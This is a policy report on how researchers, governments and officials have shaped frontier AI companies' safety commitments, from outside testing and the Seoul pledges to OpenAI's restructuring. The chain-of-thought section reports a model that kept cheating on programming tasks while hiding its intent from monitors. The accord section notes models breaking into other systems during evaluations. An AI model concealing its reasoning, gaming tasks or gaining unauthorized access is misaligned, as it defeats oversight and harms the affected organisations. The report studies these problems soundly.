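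Companies have given outside testers access on their own terms. Testers have had no general right to a fixed testing period, to publish without the company's consent, or to delay a launch. For METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning, which was much more access than ARC Evals had in 2023. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Even a tester with close access may hesitate to offend the company that grants it.

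Anthropic has gone further in its written policy by promising outside review of its own reasoning as well as tests of its models. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, outside experts must publicly review its risk reports in certain circumstances, with almost no text withheld from them. Anthropic said at the time that none of its models yet required this, though it was running pilots. Karnofsky explained that the company had set the threshold very high because outside review was both high-stakes and experimental, and it feared promising reviews that it couldn't find suitable people to do. He conceded that the threshold would ideally be lower. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how to select reviewers and what access to give them. Most of the effect of these commitments is still to come, and the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in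 September 2026 would be a larger concession.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so a person or another program can check it for signs that a model intends to cheat. In July 2025 about forty researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an appeal to keep this kind of monitoring possible. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit Apollo Research and elsewhere.

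"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" warned that developers could lose readable reasoning by accident. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else. Longer training could also make the reasoning impossible to follow, and new designs might let a model reason without writing anything down. The paper asked developers to measure how well reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model, but it did not call for a ban on any method.

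In September 2026 OpenAI said the automated graders it uses in training do not see models' reasoning. This answers one of the researchers' main worries almost exactly, but their appeal probably didn't cause it. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it had already said it should not train the model's reasoning to comply with company policy. In March 2025 its researchers showed why. When they punished a model for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The appeal drew on that result, so OpenAI was both a source of the idea and one of the companies the appeal addressed.

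The practice also has commercial uses. OpenAI doesn't show users the raw reasoning, and in 2024 it cited competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders cannot inspect its training to confirm what the graders see.

The appeal may have had more influence on measurement. In December 2025, five months after it was made, OpenAI published tests of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, which is close to what the researchers had asked for. However, some of those researchers worked at OpenAI and may have been describing work they already planned to do.

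### Anthropic's programme on model welfare

AI welfare research examines whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and what people would owe them if they did. In November 2024 the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, with colleagues, published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious or strongly agentic in the near future. They recommended that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and strong agency, and prepare policies for treating the systems with appropriate concern.

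Anthropic has done a version of all this. In April 2025 it announced a research programme on model welfare. The next month it published a welfare assessment alongside its model Claude Opus 4, which included interviews with the model by Eleos AI Research, the non-profit that Long runs. In August it let some models end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models.

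Anthropic's actions closely match the report's proposals, but the order of events weakens the case that this was outside persuasion. Kyle Fish, who co-wrote the report, joined Anthropic in September 2024, two months before it was published, and later led the company's welfare research. Anthropic hired someone who already held these views rather than adopting them after reading the report, which suggests that its leaders were open to them before the report appeared.

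In August 2025, by contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, called the study of model welfare premature and dangerous, though Microsoft had access to the same arguments as Anthropic. Anthropic's measures were also inexpensive, since storing old models uses little of a company's computing resources and very few customers have the kind of conversation a model may end. Outside scholarship gave Anthropic a vocabulary and a list of things to do, but its leaders already wanted such a list.

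### Proposals that companies left alone

Companies have been much less willing to accept a limit they could not later adjust. Wei and colleagues found only one company in favour of limiting the computing power used for new models. This was most likely OpenAI, based on the essay quoted in the pause letter. Neither OpenAI nor its rivals adopted such a limit. Frontier safety frameworks are not a substitute, because they set out what a company should do before going further but let the company judge when it has done enough.

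In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No frontier developer is known to have agreed to do so. OpenAI had promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligence, but that promise came from its own scientists and predated the request.

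The record on disclosure is mixed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics, scores developers on what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and effects after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The index did not cover the same companies each year, so the averages are a poor guide to how much any one company changed. Still, if the scoring led companies to disclose more, the effect didn't last.

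### Did companies take only what was cheap?

Every proposal that companies adopted required little of them at the time, and the ones they refused would have tied up computing power or capped their products. This supports the first part of the cynical view that companies accept an idea when it requires little of them, helps them and comes from people they might hire. It is harder to tell whether usefulness mattered separately, because the adopted proposals were also useful. A safety framework reassures customers and legislators, and outside testers find faults before the public does.

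Hiring only partly explains which proposals companies adopted. Karnofsky and Fish both went to Anthropic, and their ties surely helped their ideas get a hearing. But Hinton worked at Google until 2023, and his request for a third of research budgets failed. Three DeepMind scientists signed the pause letter, but this didn't change DeepMind's position. Connections seem to determine who gets to argue in private and help draft the document, but they don't make companies accept expensive requests.

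Researchers adjusted their proposals to what companies would accept. Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", and says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the scaling policies. When researchers leave out what companies would refuse, a high adoption rate partly reflects that restraint.

Some people who wanted a slowdown think this was a bad trade-off. One commenter on Karnofsky's post estimated that about 60 percent of the talent and funding in AI safety had shifted to evaluations and conditional promises and away from pressing governments for direct limits on training. Another thought the estimate was too high. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had defended scaling policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed advocacy for a pause but thought it lacked a coherent policy, which scaling policies could provide.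 Karnofsky replied to his critics that governments had shown even less interest in limits on training than in conditional rules. He is probably right, though the critics could answer that governments might have been more interested if more people had pressed for limits.

### When a cheap policy became expensive

A company can make a promise easily and later have to do a good deal to keep it. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping a novice produce biological or chemical weapons. Under its policy, it therefore activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which included classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content.

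Staff across Anthropic had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them fast and cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and bring in the partners that sell Claude on other platforms. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this protection without something very like the policy. He helped design the policy, so he has reason to think well of it, but he is unsure that the result was worth the effort. He also worries that the policy's emphasis on protecting model weights drew attention from more ordinary security.

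Anthropic was also paying for safeguards against a danger it had not proved. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic could have used that lack of evidence as a reason to wait. But it calls the cost reasonable, and it released Claude Opus 4 on the day it activated the safeguards, so the policy caused no publicly known delay.

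The frameworks also gave legislators a model, as METR had hoped in 2023. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier safety framework, and New York and the European Union have adopted related requirements. A company that adopted its policy voluntarily may now face legal consequences for ignoring it, although under the California law it still describes its own thresholds.

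The next levels of Anthropic's policy seemed to call for protecting model weights from the best-resourced governments. Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve this in time without something close to a pause, possibly for years. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the company's main justification, that a developer which slowed down by itself would fall behind less responsible ones.

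## What did governments get by asking for voluntary commitments?

Unlike researchers, governments can legislate if a company refuses a request, so even their polite requests carry some leverage. Between 2023 and 2026, frontier developers received four main government requests, two from the White House, one from a summit in Seoul and one from the European Union. Most leading companies signed most of the texts but kept their promises unevenly. No government is known to have punished a company for breaking a promise that was not backed by law.

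### The White House commitments, 2023

In July 2023 Joe Biden's administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI did not sign.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists all the commitments. Companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangerous uses (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also agreed to reward people who found flaws, label AI-made audio and images, and publish reports on what new models could do and where they failed. Finally, they promised to research risks to society and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

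An outsider would have struggled to catch a company breaking these promises. Officials set no standard for how much testing was enough, and only the commitment on reports required a company to report publicly on its conduct. The promises about models also covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company releasing the second-best model in the world could argue that it did not have to publish a report. For the September signatories, officials changed the wording to cover any model stronger than the company's own best.

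The White House created no body to check whether companies kept their commitments and set no penalty for breaking them. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulations (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023).

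### Did the signatories do what they promised?

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the White House's wording to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reported its model's limitations.

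The researchers gave a point for each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator only if documents that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every pairing separately and agreed on 363, about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

The sixteen companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst, with four, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table compares the average with the scores of four frontier developers.

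| Commitment (scores in percent) | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made content | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public reporting | 64 | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 |
| Research on risks to society | 55 | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Information sharing | 53 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Red-teaming | 35 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35 | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
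| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Security of model weights | 23 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| All 30 indicators | 53 | 83 | 80 | 77 | 67 |

The score for labelling is high partly because companies that make no audio or images had nothing to label and got full marks. The eight companies that do make them still averaged 84 percent, higher than the average for any other commitment.

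Weight security scored lowest, at either 17 or 22.9 percent. The researchers give the first figure in their abstract and the second in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which scores zero in their text and full marks in their table. Some of the companies that scored zero largely do not develop models and so have few weights to guard.

The study's main limit is that it counts only public evidence. A company with excellent security gets a zero if it never describes that security, and there are good reasons not to. Only the commitment on reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A zero therefore means that a company did not show it had kept a promise, which does not prove that it broke one. Wang and colleagues reply that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

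The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, though only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

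These scores don't measure the effect of signing. The researchers' automated search went back to the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it did before it signed. The researchers recommend that future signatories report on their progress, partly so that the public can see what companies did because of their commitments.

### The Seoul commitments, 2024

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

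The next month, at the summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments asked for more specific commitments. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and the company would undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

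Signatories also promised to explain publicly how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing their models. They could hold back details that would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets, but would share those details with their home governments.

This was the easiest of the voluntary promises to check because companies had promised to have a framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that month that most of the original sixteen, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still published no framework. Besides the six that METR lists, the eight seem to include IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework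 covers AI that runs on its devices.

Every signatory pledged at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't contain, but a third of the published frameworks set no conditions for halting development. So only eight of the twenty signatories have put that pledge into their own policies.

Checking whether a company follows its framework is harder still. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low. The researchers say this may be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

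Even so, the Seoul commitments probably changed what several companies did. Over half of the twelve or more companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which fits the February 2025 deadline. The frameworks are also the kind of document the governments had requested. Approaching legislation in Europe may have contributed. Still, this is the best evidence that a voluntary request led companies to act when they had not already been doing so, though only as far as writing a policy. The eight companies without a framework faced no penalty because the commitments did not include one.

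### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models on industry benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that this appeared to break the White House and Seoul promises and a code of conduct that the G7 group of rich countries agreed in 2023.

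Google's first defence was that the model was only "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told a reporter on 3 April that such releases were limited and that a model card would follow when the model was ready for full launch. But Google had just offered the model to all its free users, and had written on X that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page version, in which it described specific tests and concluded that the model had improved significantly, though not yet dangerously, in areas such as hacking. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. It had declined to tell reporters whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

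In early July a member of the British parliament asked the government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, whether Google had complied. Feryal Clark, the junior minister responsible, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She mentioned continuing talks with developers and welcomed Google's latest safety framework, but did not say whether Google had complied.

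On 29 August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians took a harder line in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). PauseAI is a campaign group whose volunteers had emailed their representatives asking for signatures. The signatories included a former defence secretary, Des Browne, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked Google for three things:

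1. a definition of deployment under which any publicly accessible model counts as deployed;
2. a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models;
3. the names of the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests.

Google denied any breach. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that the UK institute and other outside groups had checked the model. Google now named three of those other groups (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and disclosed that the UK institute had received the model only after its public release.

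On a strict reading, Google can argue that it kept its commitments. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it ran its own tests before the release. They also promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for a model's safety report. Google's argument is weaker on the promise to explain how governments take part in assessing risk, because it gave that explanation five months after the release, and only when a journalist asked about an accusation. PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, reasonably treats this as the clearest violation and the late safety report as a violation of the commitments' spirit.

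The letter seems to have achieved something small. Google refused in April to answer the question about the UK institute, then answered it in August, when the letter was about to appear. The answer also met part of the third demand, which together with the timing suggests that the letter prompted it. Google gave up very little by answering, and the replies reported by TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, contained no timetable and no new definition of deployment.

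Other companies also fell behind. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on Deep Research, which it released in February 2025. It said GPT-4.1 would have no such report because it was "not a frontier model", an argument that the scope of the White House commitments allows. xAI had released no safety report on Grok 4 by the time of the letter, more than a month after launching it. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London. The letter is therefore not evidence that Google behaved worse than its rivals.

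Google's case also shows how quickly a compliance score can go out of date. Wang and colleagues gave the company 86 percent for public reporting, based on evidence up to December 2024. Less than three months after that cutoff, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report.

### The European code of practice, 2025

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary in a narrower sense. The law behind it, the AI Act, binds companies whether or not they sign, and provides for fines. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it is obeying the law, and companies that refuse have to show this by other means.

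The code's provisions on severe risks are similar to those in the Seoul text but more exact. According to METR, signatories must sort each major risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This prevents a company from setting its only threshold at a level its model has already passed. The code also has chapters on transparency and copyright.

Meta declined to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had accepted both the White House and the Seoul commitments, which no regulator could enforce. Meta may have objected to being held to its commitments, or to the content of the code, which asked for more than the earlier texts did. Refusing to sign carried no penalty in itself and did not change Meta's legal duties.

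### The White House Accord, September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company agreed to:

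1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

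The clause about hacking clearly came from incidents that AI companies had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents. The events of the summer probably explain the accord better than any outsider's argument does.

The four-point AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

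Wang and colleagues had recommended that voluntary commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies and open to public checking. The accord does fairly well on the first two. It applies only to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it is specific enough that a reporter can ask each of them who its auditor is and which directors sit on the committee. It is weakest on public checking. The government does not appoint a common auditor, and the companies did not agree on a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Press accounts mention no date by which the four layers must be in place and no duty to publish what auditors find.

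Some signatories had already offered more than they committed to in the accord. Amodei had proposed earlier that month that independent evaluators work inside companies with access close to an employee's, whereas an auditor under the accord might see much less. Nvidia would have to change more to meet the accord, since its published policy has no capability thresholds. In early October 2026 the accord was about a week old, so it was too soon to judge whether anyone was keeping it.

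### How much were companies already doing?

The text of the White House commitments suggests that they asked for little that was new. The signatories accepted that thorough red-teaming "is essential for building successful products", and promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", which they had a commercial reason to protect anyway. OpenAI had already let ARC Evals test GPT-4 before signing.

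The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent for compliance, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which customers want to know about anyway. At Seoul, the signatories reaffirmed the White House list as "current best practices".

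Some steps are harder to attribute to other causes. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety standards. They promised the White House that same month that they would establish or join such a body, but they may have already planned the forum when they offered it as a commitment. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic, alone among the sixteen companies, made with the US AI Safety Institute are better evidence of influence. They allow government staff to examine the companies' models directly, which a company would not arrange for its own convenience.

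Even a commitment that mostly describes current practice makes it easier to notice when a company retreats from that practice. The Seoul commitments let the parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its word, instead of just saying that it ought to publish sooner.

Political change may explain some of the retreat. Google's and OpenAI's late reports came after Trump took office and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. If companies had complied partly because they expected regulation, they now had less reason to. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that standards were falling across the industry. But in 2024, when the British and American governments were both still pressing for safety measures, developers were already late in providing the access they had promised at Bletchley.

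### Templates for law

The main argument for voluntary commitments is that they prepare the way for binding ones. The Biden administration called its own list "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Companies can also try different ways of meeting a promise before legislators write one into law.

California best supports this argument, since Senate Bill 53 turns much of what companies signed at Seoul into a legal duty. Because many developers already had a safety framework, legislators could require something the industry had shown to be workable. Some of the companies that signed voluntary texts have still lobbied over binding ones. Governments don't deserve all the credit, because METR and Anthropic had the idea for safety frameworks first.

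The European case fits the argument less well. There the law came first, and the voluntary text followed to help companies comply with it.

Laws built on voluntary commitments can also inherit their faults, since a legal duty to follow a vague document does little to constrain a company. Stelling and colleagues warn that legislators increasingly treat safety frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, although many of the promises in them are too vague for that.

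Critics fear that voluntary promises take the place of law. Wang and colleagues note that a public commitment can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. In Washington, the companies intended their 2023 commitments to last until regulation arrived, but three years later the White House was asking for another voluntary text. In Britain, Peter Kyle said before the 2024 election that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. He became technology secretary, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to align more closely with the Trump administration. Miller, whose group organised the letter to Google, wants "real regulation" because "voluntary commitments are just not working".

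## What happened when outsiders had legal or purchasing power?

Developers that fell short of their voluntary promises to governments faced no penalty. In two other disputes, officials had more leverage. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could block OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business, and OpenAI changed the plan. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could punish Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic kept them, and the government blacklisted it. The state officials wanted to preserve a safeguard and the Pentagon wanted to remove two, so leverage does not always push companies towards caution.

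### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' profits. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which would also govern AGI.

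In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn its for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

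OpenAI could not recapitalize without the consent of officials. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 after hearing news of OpenAI's intentions, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

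Critics wrote to both attorneys general. When OpenAI was worth $86 billion, the consumer group Public Citizen argued that California should dissolve the nonprofit if it no longer served its purpose and give its assets to other charities (*California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*). More than 50 California labour and nonprofit groups accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets for private profit, as reported in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the PBC would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

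The best-known appeal was Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which more than 30 people sent to the two attorneys general in April. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and, by Fortune's count, nine former OpenAI employees. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure that AGI benefited humanity, not to build AGI, so the officials should ask whether the restructuring advanced or threatened that purpose.

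### The reversal and the settlement

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the offices of both attorneys general, and Altman gave employees the same reason. Altman kept much of the December plan, including turning the for-profit into a public benefit corporation and replacing capped profits with ordinary shares.

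Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta to rebut a petition from critics. OpenAI had given its critics part of what they wanted, but it did not accept that the law required it to. In the letter, which a journalist later obtained, OpenAI (2025) denied that it had breached a charitable trust or broken the rules on tax exemption, and said the petitioners' positions echoed those of competitors "who stand to gain from its downfall".

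Jennings and Bonta negotiated for several more months. On 28 October 2025 Jennings announced that she would not object, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The two officials had obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares the result with OpenAI's earlier structure and its original proposal.

| Feature | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
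|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Approval of safety and security decisions; appoints the PBC's directors |
| Majority of directors independent | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
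| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9–19%, on press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The most important concession is that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be a PBC director. In safety and security decisions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Senior executives must meet the attorneys general's staff at least quarterly, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights.

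The critics also lost a good deal. The nonprofit no longer manages the business or governs AGI, and it gave up its claim to profits above the cap. The mission does not take priority in matters such as lobbying. Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, but shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. When the deal closed, the two boards had the same members with one exception, so the nonprofit was largely supervising itself. Not For Private Gain also objects that the nonprofit's right to more shares takes effect only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when it ought to be cautious.

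Groups that wanted the attorneys general to stop the restructuring altogether failed. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, for instance, urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The restructuring went through, with a larger stake for the nonprofit.

### Did the letters or the officials change the plan?

The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit for the reversal. Jennings opened her review more than six months before *An Open Letter*, so its signatories did not cause the review. Her office says that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta, though officials like to claim victories. OpenAI also credited the two in May, when it had an obvious motive to flatter them because they still had to approve its new plan. It did so again once the deal was done, when Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone*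 that OpenAI had made "several changes" as a result of its discussions with them.

Part of the concession may have another explanation, which is that some of the control the nonprofit kept also suited OpenAI's management. In February 2025, two months before the letter, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit's board to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain mentions this in a footnote.

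The letters probably had more effect on the content of the deal. The officials had to decide which clauses would protect a mission as broad as benefiting humanity, and the former employees knew how OpenAI worked and which promises were at risk. The signatories valued OpenAI's Charter, among other things, because it includes a promise to stop competing with a safer project. A lawyer in Jennings's office later called the Charter one of the key concessions they had won. The officials may have reached the same view without the letters, since they had their own advisers and Jennings says the primacy of safety was among her aims from the start. The signatories claim only that the settlement addresses "many—though far from all" of their concerns.

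Russell had also signed the 2023 pause letter, which companies were free to ignore. In 2025 he co-signed a letter to officials whose consent OpenAI needed, and its request was narrower. Both differences helped, but the officials' power seems to have mattered more, because it is hard to imagine OpenAI changing its corporate structure over a letter sent only to its board.

The settlement should also last longer than a voluntary promise, because the attorneys general can sue if OpenAI ignores it. Some terms are easy to check, such as the 28 October 2026 deadline for OpenAI to have a second nonprofit director who did not sit on the PBC's board. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the safety committee uses its power to stop a release. The critics recommended giving the committee full-time staff and expert consultants, because part-time directors could not supervise thousands of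 employees on their own.

### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over terms that the military had already accepted. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic allowed military users to do some things it forbade other customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or shut the model off.

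In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations: he thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Department switch suppliers if it preferred.

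In February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Officials objected to a supplier having a say in how the military used its tools. Thayer (2026) defended this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argued that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its tools will work in an operation.

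The concern had some basis, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a military contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. But Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

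On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The threats seemed inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

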